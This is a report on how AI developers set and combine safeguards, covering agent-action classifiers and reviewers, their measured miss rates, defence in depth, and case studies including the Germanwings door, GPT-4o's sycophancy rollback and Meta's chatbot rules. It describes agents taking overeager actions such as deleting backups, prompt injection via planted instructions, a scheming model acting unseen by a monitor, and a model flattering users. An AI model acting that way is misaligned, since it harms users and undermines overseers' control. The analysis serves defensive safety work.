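The cut-off is one of several choices that follow from a premise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes threat modelling as a basis for choosing and testing safeguards. It says developers also consider how they will deploy the model, what attackers can do, their own resources and how much risk they will ultimately accept. They adjust a classifier's threshold to their tolerance for risk, trading recall (the share of harmful cases the classifier catches) against false alarms.

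Another of the Forum's options is to vary access by user. A developer might verify that someone is a medical researcher and then give them a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Verification changes the prior odds in the blocking rule. Suppose one in 10,000 requests from anonymous users is harmful, but only one in 1,000,000 from verified users. The misuse-prevention team would then be right about anonymous users and the product team about verified ones, and the company could block at a likelihood ratio of 10 for anonymous users and 1,000 for verified ones. This approach depends on the premise that attackers find verification hard to pass.

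By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. Trust also affects what evidence its classifier receives. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

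These choices do little against a malicious customer, because auto mode treats the user's instructions as authorisation. By August, Anthropic had designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request. The user can still run such a command by hand.

By contrast, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative example of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer considers the other 720 and denies seven.

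This placement assumes that an action inside the sandbox can do little harm, which depends on the sandbox's limits. In its internal use of Codex, for example, OpenAI allows only expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing, so they advise against treating Auto-review as protection from a scheming model.

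Auto mode has a similar gap, because the agent can edit files within the project without a check. Anthropic allows this because users can review the edits through version control, which records each change to the code. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 prompts that varied in how specific, far-reaching and risky the task was. Of the 142 actions that should have been blocked, 115 went through, a miss rate of 81%. The figures imply that 51 of these never reached the classifier, so a better classifier alone would not have stopped them. The testers designed the prompts to strain the system, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday work. The results also depend on labels assigned by a Claude model, with some human checking.

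What a team logs also depends on its premises. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. A team worried about this would want records that link requests over time. A team worried about misalignment would also want to log the agent's reasoning, which auto mode's classifier deliberately ignores. The Forum says logs can reveal patterns that live checks miss, but acknowledges that many users don't want a company to keep their conversations. For customers who handle classified material, it suggests that strict access controls without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate. The developer would then rely more on its judgement of the customer and less on monitoring.

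### Published error rates and missing base rates

Developers have begun to publish how often their classifiers make each kind of mistake.

| Safeguard | Effect on ordinary use | Result on harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, in a sample of 10,000 real ones | Missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
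| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Denied 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox | Missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham and colleagues) | Refused 0.05% of real queries | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 red-team attempts |

The middle column comes from real traffic, while most of the right-hand column comes from cases that people constructed or searched for. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. Anthropic used real overeager actions, but it had only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

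Miss rates also depend on what the developer counts as harm. The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers attacks that run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

Error rates on difficult cases don't measure error rates in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hard tests of GPT-5.3-Codex are "not representative of average production traffic". After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic similarly cautions against reading 7% as the rate on real traffic.

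Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends partly on what would happen without the safeguard. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic considers auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

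How strict a safeguard should be depends on how common dangerous actions are, even if its error rates are measured perfectly. Auto mode's classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. The weights here are the same as before, with a false block counting as 1 unit of harm and a missed dangerous action as 1,000. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then in a million actions the classifier stops 83 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so it prevents 83,000 units of harm and causes about 4,000. If only one action in a million is dangerous, it prevents 830 units on average and still causes about 4,000. The classifier is well worth using in the first case and does more harm than good in the second, but none of these documents reports how common dangerous actions are.

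Anthropic and OpenAI do not state in these documents what share of real agent actions is dangerous, what share of web pages and files contains planted instructions, or what share of customers is malicious. The August announcement comes closest. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody can calculate a base rate for all sessions from these figures without knowing how many sessions the systems flagged and how many harmful ones they missed.

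A developer can choose a threshold without estimating a base rate. During development, Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This limits the inconvenience to users, but whether the limit is too strict or too lax still depends on how common harmful requests are.

The base rate of harmful queries also affects what a published refusal rate means. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused 0.05% of all queries during a month of real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly right if almost none of the refused queries was harmful. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 queries in a million. If one query in a million is harmful, at most one of those refusals is correct.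 If one in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches them all, 100 of the refusals are correct, and the refusal rate on harmless queries is closer to 0.04%.

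## How separately designed safeguards leave gaps or defeat each other

A company can choose every cut-off sensibly and still have safeguards that work badly together. One team's measure may depend on another's, interfere with it, or fail in the same situations. Engineers have long had this problem in factories, power stations and aircraft, where some specialists guard against breakdowns and others against attackers.

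### Four relations between measures

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, compared 14 methods for analysing safety and security risks in one model. Like Lin and colleagues, they separate safety from security by intent. They distinguish four relations between safety and security measures, taken from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015). Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou, who both co-wrote that survey, had written about such relations in 2010.

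Conditional dependence means that one measure works only if another does. For example, a chemical plant may have a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The valve protects the plant only if no intruder can log in and change the pressure at which it opens.

Mutual reinforcement means that a measure taken for one purpose also helps with the other. For example, a record of every command sent to the valve helps engineers trace a fault and investigators trace an intruder.

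Antagonism is a conflict between measures. The standard example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. Kolb and colleagues also mention passwords on medical records, which protect patients' data but can delay staff in an emergency.

Independence means that the measures don't affect each other, like the sprinklers in a warehouse and the password on its payroll system.

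All four can occur in the coding agent:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | The misuse classifier works only if the security team keeps attackers from changing its settings |
| Mutual reinforcement | Access tokens that expire after an hour are worth less to a thief, and they limit the damage a mistaken agent can do |
| Antagonism | Deleting conversations quickly leaves less for an intruder to steal, but also less for abuse investigators to read |
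| Independence | Encrypting the stored model weights has no effect on how often the agent asks for approval |

Changing a design to resolve a conflict between two safeguards can make one depend on the other. If the locked door opens automatically when the fire alarm sounds, people can escape and burglars normally stay out. But Kolb and colleagues note that an attacker can then unlock the door by setting off the alarm.

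Engineers have few tools for spotting such effects. Most of the 14 methods combine or extend two older kinds of diagram, one for failures and one for attacks. None added a new way to represent how safety and security interact or to measure the trade-offs between them. Kolb and colleagues conclude that the nature of the interaction is "still ill-understood". Their search ended in 2020, so later methods may do better.

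### The cockpit door

Investigators have thoroughly documented one case of safeguards working against each other, the reinforced cockpit door. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit doors that could resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that pilots could lock and unlock from their seats.

The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators, describes the cockpit door lock on the Airbus A320 that Germanwings flew from Barcelona towards Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. Someone outside could type a code that sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots could then check a camera and open the door. In case the pilots had collapsed, there was also an emergency code that sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and, if nobody inside responded, unlocked the door for five seconds.

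A pilot could override either code by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do this repeatedly. The override is useful if a hijacker has forced the code out of a flight attendant. The lock was therefore suited to an unconscious pilot or a hijacker who knew the code, but not to a hostile pilot, because whoever was inside could keep overriding the codes.

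At 9:30:24 that morning (UTC), the captain left the cockpit. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. At 9:34:31, someone sounded the buzzer to ask to come in. The cockpit recorder then picked up calls from the cabin, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside at 9:41:06, killing all 150 people on board.

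BEA found that the people who introduced the reinforced doors had assumed the threat came from outside the cockpit. They considered terrorism more dangerous than pilot suicide, and had not fully considered a threat from inside, either at first or when they later adjusted the rules. BEA wrote that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

The US team that dealt with the design included aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants, so the mistake didn't come from leaving out people who knew about flying. The team judged the safety risks of a stronger door to be small compared with the urgent risk of another attack. The 2015 Germanwings crash also had a precedent. In November 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight, alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to the ground while someone knocked and called outside. The crash killed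 33 people. The official accident report is dated 30 March 2016, a year after the Germanwings crash.

BEA considered letting pilots open the cockpit door from outside with a fingerprint or a key, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the cockpit side. It concluded that these designs would weaken security or cost more with little or no security benefit. It still thought an attack from the cabin was the greater danger, so it did not recommend changing the door.

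### The two-person rule

Airlines could keep the door but avoid leaving a pilot alone behind it. Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines reassess the risk and keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually come in.

The BEA thought the second person could open the door and might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with another pilot beside them, so the rule could not eliminate the risk of suicide. It could also create a new security risk by letting another person into the cockpit.

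EASA then ran a survey, and its *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) reports nearly 3,800 respondents, 86% of them individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result, EASA analysed a selection of 268 answers, including all those from airlines, national authorities and trade associations. Of these respondents, 81 considered the measures effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. Among all respondents who saw additional risks, the most common concern was harm to security. EASA warned that the sample might not represent the industry. Opinions about a rare event are also weak evidence of how often it will happen.

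In July 2016, EASA let each airline decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to keep the two-person cockpit rule. The German airlines dropped it the following spring. Their association, BDL, objected to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Courthouse News, 2017). The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017) gives the figures behind this objection: 1,074 hijackings since 1931, compared with four other pilot suicides like Germanwings.

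These totals are a poor guide to the decision. Many of the hijackings happened in the first 70 years of that period, before airlines had reinforced doors. The airlines needed to know how much the extra door openings would raise the risk of a hijacking, and how much a second person would reduce the risk from a pilot left alone. Counting only suicides also leaves out pilots who fall ill.

*Single Pilot Operations?*, from Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), recounts how a Lufthansa co-pilot had a seizure on 17 February 2024 while alone in the cockpit of an Airbus A321 with 205 people on board. The captain had left a few moments earlier. According to Fox News, the captain returned after eight minutes, but the normal entry procedure failed and nobody answered the intercom. Someone outside then entered the emergency code, and the co-pilot opened the door by hand just before it would have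 unlocked automatically.

In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* restored having two authorised people in the cockpit as the preferred approach. By then EASA could draw on years of operating experience, including in the United States, China and Japan, where the policy was mandatory. It concluded that the policy had not introduced risks greater than the risk of a pilot being locked out. The recommendation is not binding, and an airline can propose an alternative if it documents an equivalent level of safety.

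In the new version, EASA also responds to some of the earlier objections by asking airlines to keep the door open as briefly as possible, train the flight attendants who enter, and leave senior cabin crew in the cabin. The immediate concern in 2015 was a pilot who meant to crash, but in 2026 EASA mainly wanted to prevent the loss of an aircraft whose only pilot in the cockpit had become incapacitated.

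### Retention limits and abuse monitoring

AI developers face a similar conflict over stored conversations. The coding agent's logs may contain a customer's source code, passwords and plans. If the security team expects an intruder to reach the logs, it will want to delete them early, and so will many customers. But the misuse-prevention team needs the same logs to find attackers who spread a harmful task over many requests.

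In March 2023, OpenAI set a default limit of 30 days on how long it kept data sent through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Suppose a customer of a company with the same limit builds malware through four harmless-looking requests, sent 20 days apart. An analyst would never see more than two requests at once. If the company kept its logs for 90 days, the analyst could see all four, but an intruder could also steal three times as many conversations, assuming steady traffic.

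Neither team has made a mistake, but problems start if one sets the retention limit without asking the other. If a privacy review cuts retention from 90 days to 30, the software that links requests over time will keep running but detect fewer attacks. A manager could easily mistake that drop for a real decline in attacks.

The company can reduce the conflict by keeping less sensitive records for longer. It could delete the text of a conversation after 30 days but keep the classifier's score and the account number for a year. An intruder would learn little from the scores. However, this works poorly against the patient attacker because each of the four requests looked harmless and would have scored low. The long-term record would also depend on the classifier, so a mistake in the classifier would weaken the investigation that might have exposed that mistake.

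Keeping the full text only for flagged conversations has the same weakness. A company that stores no text for some customers depends almost entirely on checks made while the request is running, so it may need stricter checks for those customers even if their requests are no more likely to be harmful.

### Reports that fall between two channels

Safeguards also depend on outsiders reporting failures to someone who can fix them. Many companies run a bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, and a separate channel for complaints about a model's behaviour. Each channel's scope rules reflect a threat model, because they define what counts as a problem.

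When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. It argued that model-safety problems are rarely separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a different form. In October 2025, Google launched a bounty specifically for its AI products, covering attacks that make a product take harmful actions in a user's account or leak the user's private data. Google excluded jailbreaks and other content problems, and asked people to report those through the products themselves.

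The two companies' rules had similar limits, although Google's described more ways an AI product could harm its own user. Both companies had practical reasons for these limits, since a jailbreak may work once and fail on the next attempt, and one fix seldom stops every variation. Companies revise these rules, so researchers should check the latest version before reporting a problem.

Rules like these would make it clear which team should handle some reports about the coding agent. If text planted in a web page makes the agent send a customer's token to an attacker, the report belongs with security because someone has stolen data. If a user talks the agent into writing malware, the report belongs with model safety because nobody has broken into anything.

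Suppose a researcher finds that an ambiguous comment in a code file sometimes makes an AI agent delete a customer's backups. Because this can happen without an attacker, a security reviewer may call it a model error. The output contains nothing offensive or dangerous to read, so a reviewer of harmful content may close the report as well. If the researcher can reproduce the deletion only once in 20 attempts, either reviewer has another reason to reject the report, even though an attacker could write such a comment deliberately and try it on many customers.

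Similar gaps exist between organisations. In a study of how security measures affect aviation safety, stakeholders told EASA that organisations applied terms and risk ratings differently, and that secrecy could stop them sharing intelligence. An AI company's security team may likewise withhold details of an unfixed flaw from the colleagues who train the model.

A company can check for gaps by sending both channels test reports that fit neither description and counting how many reach someone with the authority to act. Requiring the first reviewer to keep a report until another team accepts it would prevent both teams from closing it. This would take up reviewers' time, especially if most of the reports turn out to be unimportant.

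### Why layers can share a mistake

Companies often accept imperfect safeguards because they have several. This is called defence in depth, and it assumes that when one safeguard misses something, another will probably catch it.

Suppose the coding agent has two layers of protection against dangerous actions. A classifier blocks actions that the user hasn't authorised, and the agent also asks the user to confirm anything risky. In tests, each layer misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same action in 1 case in 10,000.

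Both layers rely on the premise that the person using the account is the real customer. If a thief has stolen the login, the classifier will accept the thief's instructions as authorisation, and the thief will confirm the action. Suppose this premise is false in one dangerous case in 50, and that both layers then fail. Let *q* be the chance that the premise is false and *m* each layer's miss rate when it is true. The joint miss rate is

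*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*² = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201,

or about 1 in 50. This is roughly 200 times the rate the company expected. The tests were accurate as far as they went, but they used only legitimate accounts. Over all cases, each layer by itself would miss about 3 in 100.

Adding another layer helps only if it doesn't need the same premise:

| Protection | Miss rate if the premise is always true | Miss rate if it is false in 1 case in 50 |
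|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 34 |
| Two layers with the same premise | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Three layers with the same premise | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Two layers with the same premise, plus a weak one without it that misses 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 500 |

The weak layer could be a sandbox that blocks most unfamiliar network addresses, regardless of who is using the account. Alone, it misses ten times as often as the other layers, but adding it cuts the joint miss rate to a tenth of what it was. Improving the classifier from 1 miss in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would barely lower that rate.

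The 1 in 50 figure is an average, but someone who already has a stolen login will get past both of the original layers every time.

The safeguards that failed in the Germanwings crash shared a premise of this kind. The cockpit door protected passengers only if the pilot inside was fit to fly and meant no harm. Medical certification was supposed to ensure that pilots were fit, but between yearly examinations it relied on them to report their own illnesses. BEA pointed out that mental illness can impair the judgement a pilot needs to do this, and that pilots who report an illness risk their income and career. Both safeguards therefore relied on the co-pilot and failed when he became ill.

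Multiplying miss rates is easier to justify for some machinery than for software. Khlaaf explains that engineers measure how often hardware parts fail at random, for example when radiation damages a component. Software failures are systematic: they come from a flaw in the design and recur until someone changes the design. Two copies of the same program will therefore fail on the same input. Two classifiers trained on the same list of known attacks may also fail on the same inputs, even if different teams run them.

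Attackers can also make separate layers fail together. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) notes that traditional risk assessment for computer-controlled machinery considers only physical failures. Two pumps that rarely break down on the same day may look independent in such an assessment, even though an intruder in the control network could stop both.

### Testing for a shared premise

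A team can start on paper with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a harmful event to its possible causes. Kolb and colleagues explain that engineers use these trees to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the event. For example, a fire and a locked door are together enough to trap people in a burning building, but neither is enough alone.

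For the two-layer coding agent, one minimal cut set consists of the classifier missing the action and the customer confirming it carelessly. Another has only one member, a stolen login, which means that one false premise can defeat both layers. The teams can find such a shared cause only if they describe it in the same words. If one team writes "compromised account" and another writes "user not genuine", the diagram may show two separate causes.

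Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, describes S-cube, a tool that automates some of this work for industrial control systems. The user draws the system, and S-cube generates the sequences of failures and attacks that could lead to a chosen accident, with estimated probabilities. The user can then change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Kriaa tried it on a pumped-storage hydroelectric plant, whose parts are much easier to describe than the behaviour of a language model.

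The company should also test its safeguards by deliberately making the premise false. For the coding agent, testers could take over dummy accounts and attempt dangerous actions from them. If both layers fail nearly every time, they share the premise, even if the diagram suggested otherwise.

A broader test can find shared mistakes that nobody suspected. Suppose testers make 1,000 realistic attempts, 20 of them through stolen logins, and each layer misses about 30. If the misses were independent, about one attempt would get past both layers (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03). In this example about 20 would, which would be hard to explain by chance.

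To make this comparison, the company has to run every layer on every attempt, including those another layer has already blocked. In normal use, a later layer often receives only the attempts that earlier layers let through, so ordinary logs don't record how often it would have failed on the rest. The test also needs a realistic mix of attacks, because the two layers would look independent if none of the 1,000 attempts used a stolen login.

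Both layers may miss many of the same attacks because of a false premise, or because some attacks are harder for any safeguard to catch. Testers can tell which by reading the attempts that both layers missed and rerunning them with one feature changed at a time. If the same action is blocked when it comes from a legitimate account, the stolen login was the cause. If it still gets through, the action itself is hard to recognise, and the company may need a better classifier.

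## How launch decisions weigh product measures against safety concerns

Before a launch, an AI company has to weigh very different kinds of evidence. A product team may have results from thousands of users, a misuse-prevention team may have a score on a set of harmful requests, and an experienced tester may have only a feeling that something is wrong. The launch decision depends largely on which of these the company has agreed in advance can stop a release.

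### Which evidence can stop a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's launch process step by step. OpenAI published it after releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too much.

OpenAI's engineers build each update from many small changes, which they often test separately and then combine in one candidate model. The candidate goes through several checks:

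| Check | What it covers | Could it stop a launch in April 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI states no blocking rule |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | OpenAI states no blocking rule |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
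| Tests for invented facts and deception | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Seldom, as OpenAI used them more to track progress |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and use | OpenAI states no blocking rule |

OpenAI also tests whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has staff and outsiders red-team them.

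Most of the tests that could stop a launch therefore reflected a misuse threat model. An engineer who found that the model gave criminals useful help had a recognised reason to stop the release. There was no launch test for flattering people into bad decisions, so a colleague who thought the model was doing this had to persuade someone that this was a reason to stop it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

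Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update changed memory, added fresher data, and introduced a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

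The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, completing the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could clearly see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

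The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, which the thumbs-up signal had already rewarded in training. If people enjoy flattery, both the signal and the test will favour a flattering model.

Return visits have a similar weakness, because a rise in daily use could reflect either a more helpful product or more dependent users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. In autumn 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at MIT had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. Those with the worst mental and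 social outcomes were, on average, the ones who used ChatGPT most. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more.

An average can also hide a severe effect on a few people. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update doubled that rate, and the company tested it on 10,000 users while another 10,000 kept the old version. It would expect about 14 such users in the first group and 7 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the update also raised the share of users who return each day from 50% to 52%, the first group would have about 200 more returning users than the second, which chance alone would seldom produce.

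With about 34,000 users in each group, the doubling would stand out as clearly as the rise in returns. OpenAI could easily have run a trial that large. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. But a larger trial would reveal the doubling only if someone counted the signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

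### A concern without a number

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so measuring the problem was feasible.

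The accounts differ on how specific the testers' objection was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem internally but never recorded it as a formal finding. In that case, the decision-makers would have received a vaguer warning than the team had in mind.

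OpenAI now says the launch was "the wrong call". But hindsight may make the testers look more reliable than anyone could have known at the time, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out well. Their unease was weak evidence if they objected to nearly every update, but strong enough to justify a short delay under the blocking rule if they rarely objected.

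OpenAI responded by committing to treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only indirect measurements or testers' judgement and A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned an optional early phase, for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback. These commitments will be hard to keep if another update is popular but testers dislike it for reasons they can't quantify.

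According to OpenAI's explanation, the people who approved the launch mistakenly took users' approval as a sign that the model was good for them. The reporting suggests that priorities mattered too. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that tracking how often people used the chatbot had been controversial inside OpenAI in 2023. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company watches this rate "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Her reply was about engagement in general and did not address the HH decision.

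The withdrawal doesn't show which explanation carried more weight, because loud user complaints would have moved both a team that cared only about usage and one that cared about harm.

OpenAI replaced the withdrawn update with the March version, known as GG. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on the social platform X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Its leaders must have known that GG flattered users, though they may have assumed the flattery was annoying but harmless.

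### Meta's rules for chatbot conversations

At Meta, several departments had approved a written rule that allowed the disputed behaviour. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. Global News republished the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

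According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write false statements about living people if it labelled the statements as untrue.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said those passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and he acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policy inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters pointed out, and it declined to provide the updated document.

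None of this depends on unnamed sources, but it leaves open how the passages were approved. If Stone is right, staff from three departments approved rules that contradicted the company's own policy. With such a long document, each department could easily have checked the parts it knew about and assumed that another had checked the rest. Otherwise, people read the passages and accepted them. The list of approvers doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't mention child-safety staff, although some of them may have been counted as public policy staff.

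In early 2024, some safety staff objected to Meta's plans for romantic chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general obtained their emails and messages for a lawsuit against the company, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes those that became public in January 2026. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and worried that teenagers could come to use them mainly for sexual conversation.

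The filing contains nothing written by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, so his views are known only from other people's accounts. One employee relayed in a message that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. He apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point. According to a summary of a 20 February 2024 meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public message about choice and non-censorship. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

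Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The state did choose which messages to file, and they are much better evidence of staff's objections than of Zuckerberg's reasons for his decisions.

Most of the dispute seems to be about priorities. In the messages Reuters describes, nobody disputes the safety staff's concern that the chatbots could have sexual conversations. Parental controls would have let parents overrule a teenager's choice, and people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether parents should have that power. But Clegg's worry rested on a prediction about what teenagers would mostly use the companions for, which Meta could have tested with a limited release. In January 2026, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions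 entirely until it had built a new version.

### Whether to report a user to the police

Similar concerns can conflict in decisions about individual users. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. After human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The authorities say the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

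O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral. She also described the competing concern, the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly. OpenAI had some reason to expect objections. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were incensed when the company disclosed in a blog post that it might report users who threatened others.

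The evidence of a staff debate comes from The Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Journal's report that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some urged senior managers to contact the police. The Decoder attributes the decision not to alert the authorities to management, while Fortune (2026) reports that the staff themselves made it.

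Victims and the provincial government have since made stronger claims in court. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty complaints filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but were overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, had been involved in the decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part.

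British Columbia's own lawsuit makes the slightly different allegation that reviewers found a credible risk but OpenAI's leaders held the case to a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The province has not seen the conversations. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that officials asked for them and OpenAI refused, although the company shared them with the police after the shooting.

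The strictness of the threshold may explain much of the outcome. Suppose that for each flagged user who really intends violence, the company flags 1,000 who don't. Suppose also that a user with violent intent has a 50% chance of mentioning each of three details, namely the target, the means and the timing, while a harmless user has a 10% chance of mentioning each. If the details are independent, two simple rules give very different results:

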